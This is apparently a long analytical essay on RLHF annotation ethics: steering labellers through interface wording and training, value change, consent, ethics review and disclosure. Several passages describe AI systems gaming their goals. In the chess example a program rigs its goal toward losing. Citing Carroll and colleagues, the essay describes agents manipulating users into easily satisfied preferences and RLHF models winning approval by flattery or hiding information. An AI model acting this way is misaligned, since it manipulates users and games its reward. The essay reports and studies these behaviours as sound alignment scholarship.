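An unriggable process can go wrong too. Suppose a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and will earn a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the goal so that it earns the point if its own side loses. With either goal, the program has a half chance of being rewarded for a white win and a half chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the change makes no difference on average to which side is favoured. But the program will make the change, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

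In labelling, the designer's choice of interface corresponds to the child's choice of parent, and the labellers' reward function is one of the facts about the world. If one interface steered people perfectly toward partial return and another toward regret, their answers in the corridor example would be almost opposite. Both sets of answers would still follow from the same rewards, and an algorithm that used the matching preference model for each set could infer those rewards from either, given enough informative pairs. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are claiming that the interface changes the evidence about the reward function but not the reward function itself.

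If labellers settle what they value while answering, the interface is more like the parents who disagree, and the designer partly chooses the reward function by choosing the question. The two situations can look alike from outside. An algorithm that assumes the partial return model for both sets of labels will infer different rewards even if nobody's values have changed, because the model is wrong for one set. A learned reward function that depends on the interface is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the interface changed anyone's values. Stable averages are also weak evidence that values stayed the same, because individual changes can cancel out, as in the chess example.

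Armstrong and colleagues also offer a remedy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it is told to maximise what someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. A developer could likewise try to learn the rewards that people would have expressed through some default interface. This would stop the choice of interface from determining the goal, but the default could still be wrong. In the simulations, the default was to ask the mother, and the researchers stipulated that her answer was correct. If an ordinary labelling screen were the default, its influence on people's answers would be built into the goal.

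### Reward functions that change

Armstrong and colleagues ask whether learning tracks a goal that already exists. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that people's goals change. A person's cognitive state, in their framework, includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function. A system influences a person if it changes which states they are likely to pass through, compared with doing nothing.

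By this definition, even a temporary shift counts as influence. The definition also requires a comparison with leaving people alone, but the control groups in the steering experiments also learned the game and labelled paths. This difference hardly matters for a twenty-minute game, but it could matter a lot for someone who labels chatbot replies full-time for a year.

However, Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would infer from the person in their current state. This definition nearly settles the question in advance. If the technique always assumes partial return, showing people a score will change what it infers, and therefore their reward function, even if they want exactly what they wanted before. Carroll and colleagues know that existing techniques mix up wants with beliefs, biases and moods, and they leave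 open which changes should count. But they point out that excluding any of these factors requires a way to separate it from the rest. For Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, that factor is the rule people use to compare paths, and they could separate it in the delivery game because they already knew the rewards.

The framework is more useful once someone's values have changed, because it shows that a developer has to choose which values to serve. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe them. They call such cases normatively ambiguous, because no way of treating Bob is best by both his current values and the ones he would then have. Labellers who learned to judge replies by immediate comfort and came to believe in that standard would present the same problem. Training a chatbot on their later labels would favour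 their new values, but training it on their earlier labels could hold them to views they had good reason to abandon. Asking them again every few months may not help, since people whose views have shifted will sincerely confirm the new ones.

Carroll and colleagues propose one standard that doesn't require choosing between a person's earlier and later values. A way of acting is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For an interface, this would mean asking whether people, both before and after steering, rate the resulting agent at least as highly as having no agent. A labeller could dislike the partial return rule and still be happy with the agent it produced. In many of their examples, only doing nothing meets this demanding standard.

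### When the learning agent does the influencing

A designer who picks an interface and an agent that influences its labellers can both change people's answers, but they have different reasons to. An agent gets more reward when people acquire goals that are easy to satisfy. In the example with Bob, the first conspiracy video gives the system a reward of -100, because he still objects, and every later one gives +100. The total is positive by the third video, so a system that maximises his approval at each moment and looks at least three steps ahead will convert him, even if nobody intends it to. Looking only one step ahead isn't a reliable fix, because clickbait is rewarded immediately.

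Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted people's labels to follow a rule, and had nothing to gain from making people like coins more. They chose from a few interfaces that anyone can read and test against a control group. An agent in training tries many more behaviours and keeps those that earn reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF may train a language model to win labellers' approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information, because labellers judge its replies after reading them.

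The contrast is weaker for a developer who tries many interfaces and keeps the one whose labels produce the highest satisfaction scores. That developer is searching for easily satisfied labellers much as an agent would, only more slowly. The two kinds of influence can also combine. In the procedure that Christiano and colleagues used, labelling continues while the agent trains, so a fixed question determines which of the agent's tricks are rewarded. Flattery might earn more reward, for instance, when labellers are asked about a reply's immediate outcomes than when they are asked how the user will fare next week, though no one seems to have tested this.

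### How to tell the two effects apart

The delivery game allows an unusually clean test because the two preference models imply the same preference on some pairs of paths. If every move has a certain outcome and two paths start in the same cell and end in the same cell, their difference in regret comes entirely from the rewards along the way, as does their difference in partial return. Steering people toward partial return or toward regret should therefore make no difference to how they label these pairs if it changes only the rule they use to compare paths. If the two groups do label them differently, steering has changed something besides that rule.

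That something could be how carefully people answer rather than what they value, but a second comparison can tell the two apart. Suppose one pair of paths differs by a coin and another by a stretch of brick, each worth 1 point, so 73 per cent of people choose the better path in each pair.

| What steering did | Choose the path with the coin | Choose the path without brick |
|---|---|---|
| Changed only the rule for comparing paths | 73% | 73% |
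| Made people twice as sensitive to every difference | 88% | 88% |
| Made people value coins twice as much | 88% | 73% |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave all three groups in the training experiment the same pairs, and both paths in a pair began in the same cell. Their published data may contain enough pairs with matching ends for a preliminary analysis, though with ten people per group, chance could strongly affect the results.

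Outside the game, researchers would have to measure values before and after steering by some means other than the labels, and behaviour is a good candidate. People trained in partial return could drive again after labelling. If they still drove straight to the destination, they would have learned to answer a question without changing what they wanted. For chatbots, researchers could let labellers choose which of two assistants to use for a month. Asking people about their values beforehand may lead them to form a view in order to answer and then stick to it. Researchers could see how much this matters by giving the first measurement to only a random half of the labellers.

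Researchers could also ask people a neutral question later. If their answers return to where they started, steering probably had no lasting effect on their values, although it may have had a temporary one. A lasting change could still come from habit, which is how Treiman and colleagues interpreted the one they found in people who had trained an AI to play the ultimatum game. A new task that involves the same values but looks nothing like the old one would help distinguish habit from a change in values, since a habit of picking the higher score should not affect answers when no scores are shown.

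Finally, people may be doing what they think the researchers want. To measure this, researchers could take two untrained groups, telling one that they expect people to choose the path with the higher score so far and the other that they expect the reverse. The difference between the groups' choices would show how much people change their answers to please researchers. If training changed labels no more than these statements did, most of its effect could be compliance.

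Compliance would not be a problem for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in the delivery game. People who follow a rule to please the researchers, without changing their own opinion of it, change only their answers. Because they apply the rule to known rewards, their labels still carry the right information. A compliant labeller comparing chatbot replies has no known rewards, so they have to guess what the developer values, and the algorithm will record that guess as the labeller's own values.

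## When steering labellers is permissible

Whether a labeller should follow a rule just because the developer wants it depends on what the developer hired the labeller to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three jobs labellers can have and finds that developers seldom say which one they mean.

### Three jobs for a labeller

In the first job, which Coyne calls extension, labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Labellers should answer as the designers would, and designers may overrule labels they disagree with. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT this way.

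Labellers provide evidence when they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are making a mistake. Coyne's example of labellers providing evidence is Anthropic's early RLHF work, in which the company mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not drop people for disagreeing.

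When labellers have authority, their decision about what the system should do gives the designers a reason to follow it because of who made it, much as a vote does, even if it isn't the best decision. Coyne doesn't think one paid worker has this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. The company still hires the group and sets up the process, which seems to undermine the group's independence. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies to supervise government and then keep those agencies at arm's length.

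Some of these jobs are incompatible. A company can't pick labellers who agree with it, correct them when they stray, and then present them as independent representatives of the public. The jobs of providing evidence and providing authority are easier to combine. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court chose the jurors.

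### One question in all three jobs

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has fallen out with his oldest friend. Reply A reassures him that he did nothing wrong. Reply B asks how his friend would describe the quarrel. Labellers must answer the question "Which reply has better immediate outcomes?", which is the delivery game's partial-return question with one word changed. Of 100 labellers, 80 choose A. If the question had been which reply the chatbot should give, only 40 would have chosen A.

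If the labellers' job is extension, this can be a good instruction. The company may have built a system that learns the immediate effect of each reply and predicts on its own where the conversation will lead. That system needs labels about immediate effects, and the question elicits them. A labeller who chooses B because it would help the man next week has misunderstood the job.

The same question causes bias if the company wants evidence about which replies people consider good. It will conclude that 80 per cent of people favour A, when the true figure is 40. Collecting more labels won't help, because the new labellers will answer the same question. Later training on single replies won't help either, because it takes no account of what happens afterwards. The answers are good evidence about immediate effects, and the bias comes from the company interpreting them as evidence of something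 more.

Now suppose the company has asked a representative panel to decide how the chatbot should treat people in distress. A large part of that decision is whether to comfort people now or help them later. By asking only about immediate outcomes, the company has made that choice for the panel. This encroaches on the panel's authority even if its members would have reached the same result, because they never had the chance to weigh the later consequences.

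Someone has to write the panel's question, and Coyne accepts that designers will choose which values to ask about and how to combine the answers. But a question such as "How should the chatbot respond to people in distress?" can set a topic without specifying which reasons count. Letting the panel rewrite its question would add a further protection.

Coyne does not discuss steering people toward a preference model, so applying his three jobs to it is an inference. He argues that the wording of a question should suit the job. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests evidence, and asking whether the system should be able to produce an output suggests authority.

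In the delivery game, labellers applied the researchers' rewards, which is close to extension. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to use steering to learn reward functions that only the labellers know. The labellers would then be a source of evidence, so steering them in practice needs a justification that the experiments did not require.

### Different jobs within one project

Coyne recommends dividing labelling by the kind of judgement and designing a separate process for each. The table's first two columns give his examples and recommendations, and the third is an inference about steering.

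| Judgement | Labellers' job | Steering that this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | The company can set a standard and train people to apply it |
| Is its advice about a dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about facts | The company can clarify the question but shouldn't hint at the answer |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | The company can explain the task but shouldn't suggest how easily people ought to take offence |
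| Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | The company shouldn't decide alone which reasons count |

The question about the election has a factual answer, but Coyne treats whether to state it as a matter for democratic input. On style, he gives more weight to the company's property rights and its interest in its reputation.

A screen that asks only which reply is "better" combines all of these judgements, so any steering affects them all. Separate questions would let a company train people thoroughly on tone without steering their judgements about politics. They would also cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each judgement counts when they conflict. Coyne leaves that problem open, though he points out that a single combined score also weights each judgement, without anyone having to defend the weights.

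### Arguments for steering

Every interface influences answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues emphasise. One argument for steering is that if influence is unavoidable, a developer may as well choose an influence that makes the labels easier to interpret. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch resisted a similar argument about public policy. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they hold that deliberately shaping a choice imposes one person's will on another, even if accidental influences would have been just as strong.

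Their objection is weaker once a developer knows how the ordinary question affects labellers' answers. A developer who knows that "Which path do you prefer?" favours regret, and keeps the question, is also choosing to influence labellers. The ordinary question therefore needs a justification too, though this doesn't make every influence acceptable.

Steering can also make a labeller's task clearer. Coyne cites InstructGPT's instruction to labellers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Labellers could have taken this to mean by the company's standards, their own or the public's. If they interpret it differently, the dataset will mix answers to several questions, with no record of which question each labeller answered. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why labellers so often disagree.

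A more specific question would spare people the guesswork, but it would help them say what they mean only if it were about something they wanted to say. The question about the highest score so far was clear, but people only had to calculate a sum to answer it.

Steering may also be justified for the labeller's sake. The person who preferred the clip of a scrape to the clip of an approaching crash still minds scrapes. If a company misreads that choice as indifference to scrapes, then advertises its car as driving the way people prefer, it attributes to the labeller an opinion they don't hold. This arguably wrongs the labeller as well as damaging the product. That moral claim is an inference, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat misreading as a technical problem.

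However, the company could prevent the misreading by changing its algorithm, without asking anything of the labeller, so it needs a reason to make people adapt instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the reason that no single preference model will describe everybody. They also suggest collecting several sets of labels, each steered toward a different model. In the lottery example, partial return labels show that winning is better than losing, and regret labels show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. People who answer both questions can express both judgements, so the developer doesn't have to discard one to make the other readable. This would require more labels, and nobody has yet tested whether the combination produces better reward functions.

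### Arguments against steering

The developer chooses the target model, often for convenience. Partial return, for example, is simple, but its simplicity is unrelated to what labellers want to express.

A developer who chooses a target preference model for convenience should have to show that it also produces good behaviour. Training labellers toward partial return, for example, made the learned driving worse. If the method does work, the choice can be defended. A preference model doesn't specify which values people should have, so a convenient one need not favour the developer's interests, and a cheaper method that interprets labels correctly could benefit users too.

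A second objection is that steering makes labels less useful for correcting designers' mistakes, as in the hypothetical delivery company whose labels no longer showed the danger to children. Unsteered labels can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. Defenders of steering could answer that developers would learn more by asking people directly what the score leaves out, because a click gives no reason and developers may dismiss it as noise. But developers can only ask about problems they have thought of, or hope that people will remember to mention the others.

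Steering also affects people who never see the labelling screen, and the labeller's consent doesn't cover them. A labeller can read the question and quit, but the man who quarrelled with his friend can't see why the chatbot is so soothing, and a child in the street has no say in how the van learned to drive.

The same is true of most products. Drivers don't approve the design of their brakes, but they can hold the manufacturer responsible if the brakes fail. Coyne notes that extension likewise leaves responsibility with the developer, whereas evidence and authority shift some of it to the labellers. A company that openly imposes its own standard is therefore easier to hold to account than one that claims to have listened to the public.

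This reply fails when a company steers its labellers and then uses them to deflect blame. If the company controls the answers but describes them as independent human judgements, it seems less responsible for any harm than it is. Coyne calls this mismatch between a company's public account and its actual process "misattribution" and compares it to "agency laundering", a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham.

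### Whether subtle steering is worse

Rewording a question looks like a nudge because labellers are unlikely to notice the change. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented while leaving every option open, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which defends what they called libertarian paternalism (Bovens, 2008, *The Ethics of Nudge*). According to *The Philosophers' Magazine*, critics find nudges manipulative or disrespectful because nudges are thought to exploit unconscious biases.

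On one definition, a nudge would have no effect on a perfectly rational person. Rewording a question doesn't fit this definition very well, because a perfectly rational labeller could give different answers to "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which ask about different things. The developer doesn't need to exploit any weakness in the labeller's reasoning to change the answer.

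The usual defence of nudges doesn't apply to labellers either. Paternalists say that nudges help people make better choices for themselves. A labeller gains nothing from giving labels that fit partial return, unless the new question makes the work easier or lets them express their view more accurately.

Hausman and Welch, in a passage quoted by Gingerich (2015), argue that attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation threaten liberty as much as open coercion does. A labeller who answers a reworded question can still examine both paths and make up her own mind, so this kind of steering leaves most of that control intact. However, she may not know how the company will use her answer.

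That gap is closer to a danger that Parmer (2023) describes in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. Parmer argues that nudges are compatible with reasoning well, but that designers can exploit this by relying on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends. A labeller might think carefully about which reply will comfort the man most, answer correctly, and so help to build a chatbot that she would have objected to, without having had a chance to consider the purpose her reasoning served.

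Subtle steering can also be considerate. *The Ethics of Nudging* points out that some nudges respect autonomy by letting people save their time and attention for what matters most to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed rewording partly so that people wouldn't need an explicit understanding of the preference model. Labellers might reasonably feel insulted if the company decided they didn't need to know what their answers were for, though few would feel that way about not being taught the regret model.

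A developer can spare people the lesson without hiding the purpose of the wording. To check whether secrecy affects the labels, it could ask two randomly assigned groups the same question and explain the wording to only one. If the labels match, the developer loses nothing by telling everyone. If they differ, it needs to find out whether the explanation corrected a misunderstanding, provoked an objection or made people try to please the developer. None of the five steering experiments included this comparison.

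Training is more open because people learn the rule, but they may still be misled about the reason for it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues told the partial return group that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far. The corridor example shows that this is wrong as a claim about good driving. It would have been more accurate to say that the researchers needed people to choose by that rule.

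Training also gave people little chance to contest the rule, since the researchers asked whether they agreed with it only after the labelling. It puts more pressure on people than a single sentence does, because they have to practise the rule and accept corrections.

Openness and freedom from pressure can therefore conflict. Training gives labellers more information, but rewording leaves them freer to answer as they see fit. For a matter such as tone, a reworded question with a one-line explanation would probably be enough. Where values are at stake, open training is better than unexplained rewording, provided that labellers can object and someone has to consider their objections.

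### Whether labellers count as research subjects

Research on people normally requires an ethics board's oversight, but it isn't obvious that this covers paid labellers. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, examine the question under the Common Rule, the US federal regulations for institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow them. One way to count as a human subject is for a researcher to obtain information about you by interacting with you or intervening in your environment, and then use or study it.

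Whether labellers count as human subjects depends largely on whether the information they provide is about themselves. A worker who marks the nouns in a sentence provides information about the sentence. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that most labellers are extra members of the research team. They point out that researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. If the work is the same, its classification shouldn't depend on who does it. They add that if everyone who supplied information for research were a human subject, every scientist who talked to a colleague would be one too.

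Workers are clearly human subjects when researchers randomly assign them to different procedures and study how they respond. Kaushik and colleagues cite one of their own earlier experiments as an example. Some workers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each, while others earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a language model. The researchers compared the questions from the two groups.

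By this standard, the participants in the steering experiments were human subjects, since the researchers assigned them to interfaces and studied how they chose. A company that adopts the question that worked best would usually not be studying its labellers. If it compares two wordings to improve its own product, its status is less clear, because the rules define research by its aim of producing generalisable knowledge. Many companies aren't bound by these rules at all. The same question could therefore need approval in a university study of 10 people but not when a company shows it to thousands of workers. This is an inference from the rules, but it shows why ethics boards can't be the only safeguard against bad steering.

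Kaushik and colleagues identify a loophole in ethics review that exists even within universities. One team can collect labels, use them only to train a model, and publish them with anonymous worker codes. A second team can then use the codes to study the workers. Each project might avoid review, although a single project that did both would need it. Researchers have already used public datasets to train models that predict which worker wrote a text. A company could similarly publish labels collected under two wordings and leave others to study how the wording changed people's answers.

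They propose adding the word "releases" to the regulation, so that researchers would need approval to collect data they plan to publish if others could use it to study the workers. A team could still split its work into two projects without publishing anything in between, so they also want boards to review related projects together. Researchers would have to say in advance what questions they might later use the data to answer, which is difficult in a field where questions often arise after collection.

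They don't want boards to treat every labeller as a subject. Where labelling is just work, they would rely on employment and workplace protections. That seems right for pay and safety, but those protections don't obviously cover cases where a company misrepresents what its workers think.

Compliance is also hard to judge from outside. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers that used crowdsourcing at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it. Many of the others may not have needed review. But when a study involves human subjects, researchers need an ethics board to confirm any exemption, however harmless the study is.

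### The missing consent form

An ethics board approved the display experiment, but participants never saw the approved consent form. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this error affected people who accepted the study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They reported it to the board, which allowed them to use the data.

The risk was low, since people were playing a driving game for $5, and the researchers disclosed the mistake in their published appendix. But the board's permission to keep the data is different from the participants' consent. Accepting a paid task doesn't show that someone knows they are taking part in research or what it involves.

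They might not have learned about the steering even if they had seen the form. Researchers can have good reason to withhold that information until the study ends, because participants who know the hypothesis may change their answers to fit it. A company has less excuse for withholding it during months of routine labelling, because it is no longer testing a hypothesis. Its workers also risk losing income if they refuse, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they approve.

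### What the public can find out

Even if labellers consent to being steered, everyone else remains uninformed. D'Alonzo and colleagues studied OpenAI's technical reports, product documents and descriptions of its models' safety, going back to 2017. They focused on how companies choose and instruct labellers, because these decisions affect which values a system learns. They concluded that current disclosure about RLHF doesn't allow people with different values to meaningfully evaluate the finished systems.

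D'Alonzo and colleagues call for much stronger standards of transparency and compare RLHF with survey research. When a newspaper reports that 80 per cent of people favour something, readers can ask what the question was. The comparison suggests that a company that says its chatbot follows human preferences should publish the question its labellers answered, any training they received, and the rule it used to interpret their choices. This list is an inference from D'Alonzo and colleagues' argument and from the steering experiments.

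In a related proposal, Lambert and colleagues say users should be able to see the preferences that developers intended a model to have. They suggest it would be even better if users could choose a model that matches their own preferences, although this would be technically difficult. Choice would help the man with the chatbot more than the child in the street, because the child isn't a customer of the delivery company.

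### Limits that could work in practice

These sources directly support public disclosure. Telling labellers about the target goes a step further and is an inference. The explanation needn't involve any mathematics. In the example of the quarrel, the screen could say, "Judge only how he will feel right away. Our system works out the later effects itself." A company that trains its chatbot on single replies couldn't honestly write the second sentence, so having to explain the target would expose the case in which the question is most misleading.

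Disclosure may change the labels. People seem to have changed their choices in the ultimatum game when they learned that an AI would train on them. This matters little if the labels are meant to extend the company's standard and people still apply it. If the labels are meant to be evidence, the company could explain the target to a random half of its labellers first and compare the two groups' labels.

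Labellers should also be able to dissent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered a "can't tell" button and discarded the answers of people who used it. In the training experiment, the control group used it for 27 of 500 pairs, the group trained in regret for 9, and the group trained in partial return for 3. Training may have made the comparisons easier or made people less willing to admit doubt. Either way, the button doesn't help someone who knows what the rule requires but thinks it gives the wrong answer.

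A second button could let a labeller who chooses A under the rule record that they would otherwise choose B. The algorithm would use the first answer, and the developer would examine the second. At the delivery company, these objections could have exposed the danger to children. This proposal is an inference from the problem of lost corrections. Coyne's argument implies that designers can overrule the objections if the labeller's job is extension, but should take them seriously if it is evidence. Designers should read the objections in both cases.

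Some people won't press the extra button, so a developer could also keep a small group of labellers it doesn't steer. Of 10,000 labels, it might collect 500 from this group with an ordinary question. If 30 per cent of those contradicted the target model, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or more if each person supplied many labels. This would partly answer Lambert and colleagues' 2023 question of how to measure an interface's effect on the data.

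Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used control groups to test steering, but they don't propose keeping one during routine labelling, so this limit is also an inference. Comparing the two groups would show whether their labels differ, but not which labels are better, because the ordinary question also influences labellers. Someone would have to examine the contradictory pairs to find out whether people were applying a different rule or cared about something the score left out.

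Another possible limit is to steer only how people understand the task, without trying to change their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their aim this way, but they don't treat it as a moral requirement. The two can also be hard to separate. For example, telling people to ignore how the quarrelling man will feel next week could be an instruction about the task or about their values.

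One test is whether a later step restores what labellers have set aside. If a planner works out the long-term effects and counts them by the labellers' own standards, ignoring them on the screen does little harm. If nothing restores them, the instruction amounts to treating them as unimportant. The delivery company's score fails this test. For extension, the company can also steer values, provided that it does so openly and doesn't present the result as what the public wants.

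Finally, the people a system affects could review the target preference model before labelling begins. Coyne's argument supports this where reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. He describes one version, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative or otherwise legitimate writes the principles that a language model applies. Extending such a review to preference models is an inference.

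Reviewers could judge the steering from plain descriptions and examples, without comparing partial return with regret. Residents along a delivery route could read that "Labellers will judge the van by time and fuel, and ignore how close it comes to people," and would probably object at once. A panel reviewing the chatbot could look at a few pairs of replies where the proposed question and an ordinary one lead labellers to different choices, and say which choice the system should learn from.

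The wording of these descriptions would influence the reviewers too, so review can't remove framing altogether. It would help if reviewers could see the alternatives and change the question, which labellers normally can't do. Review takes time and money, and it would be excessive for a driving game or a chatbot's punctuation. It is easier to justify for a vehicle on public streets, where the people at risk may never have agreed to use the product.
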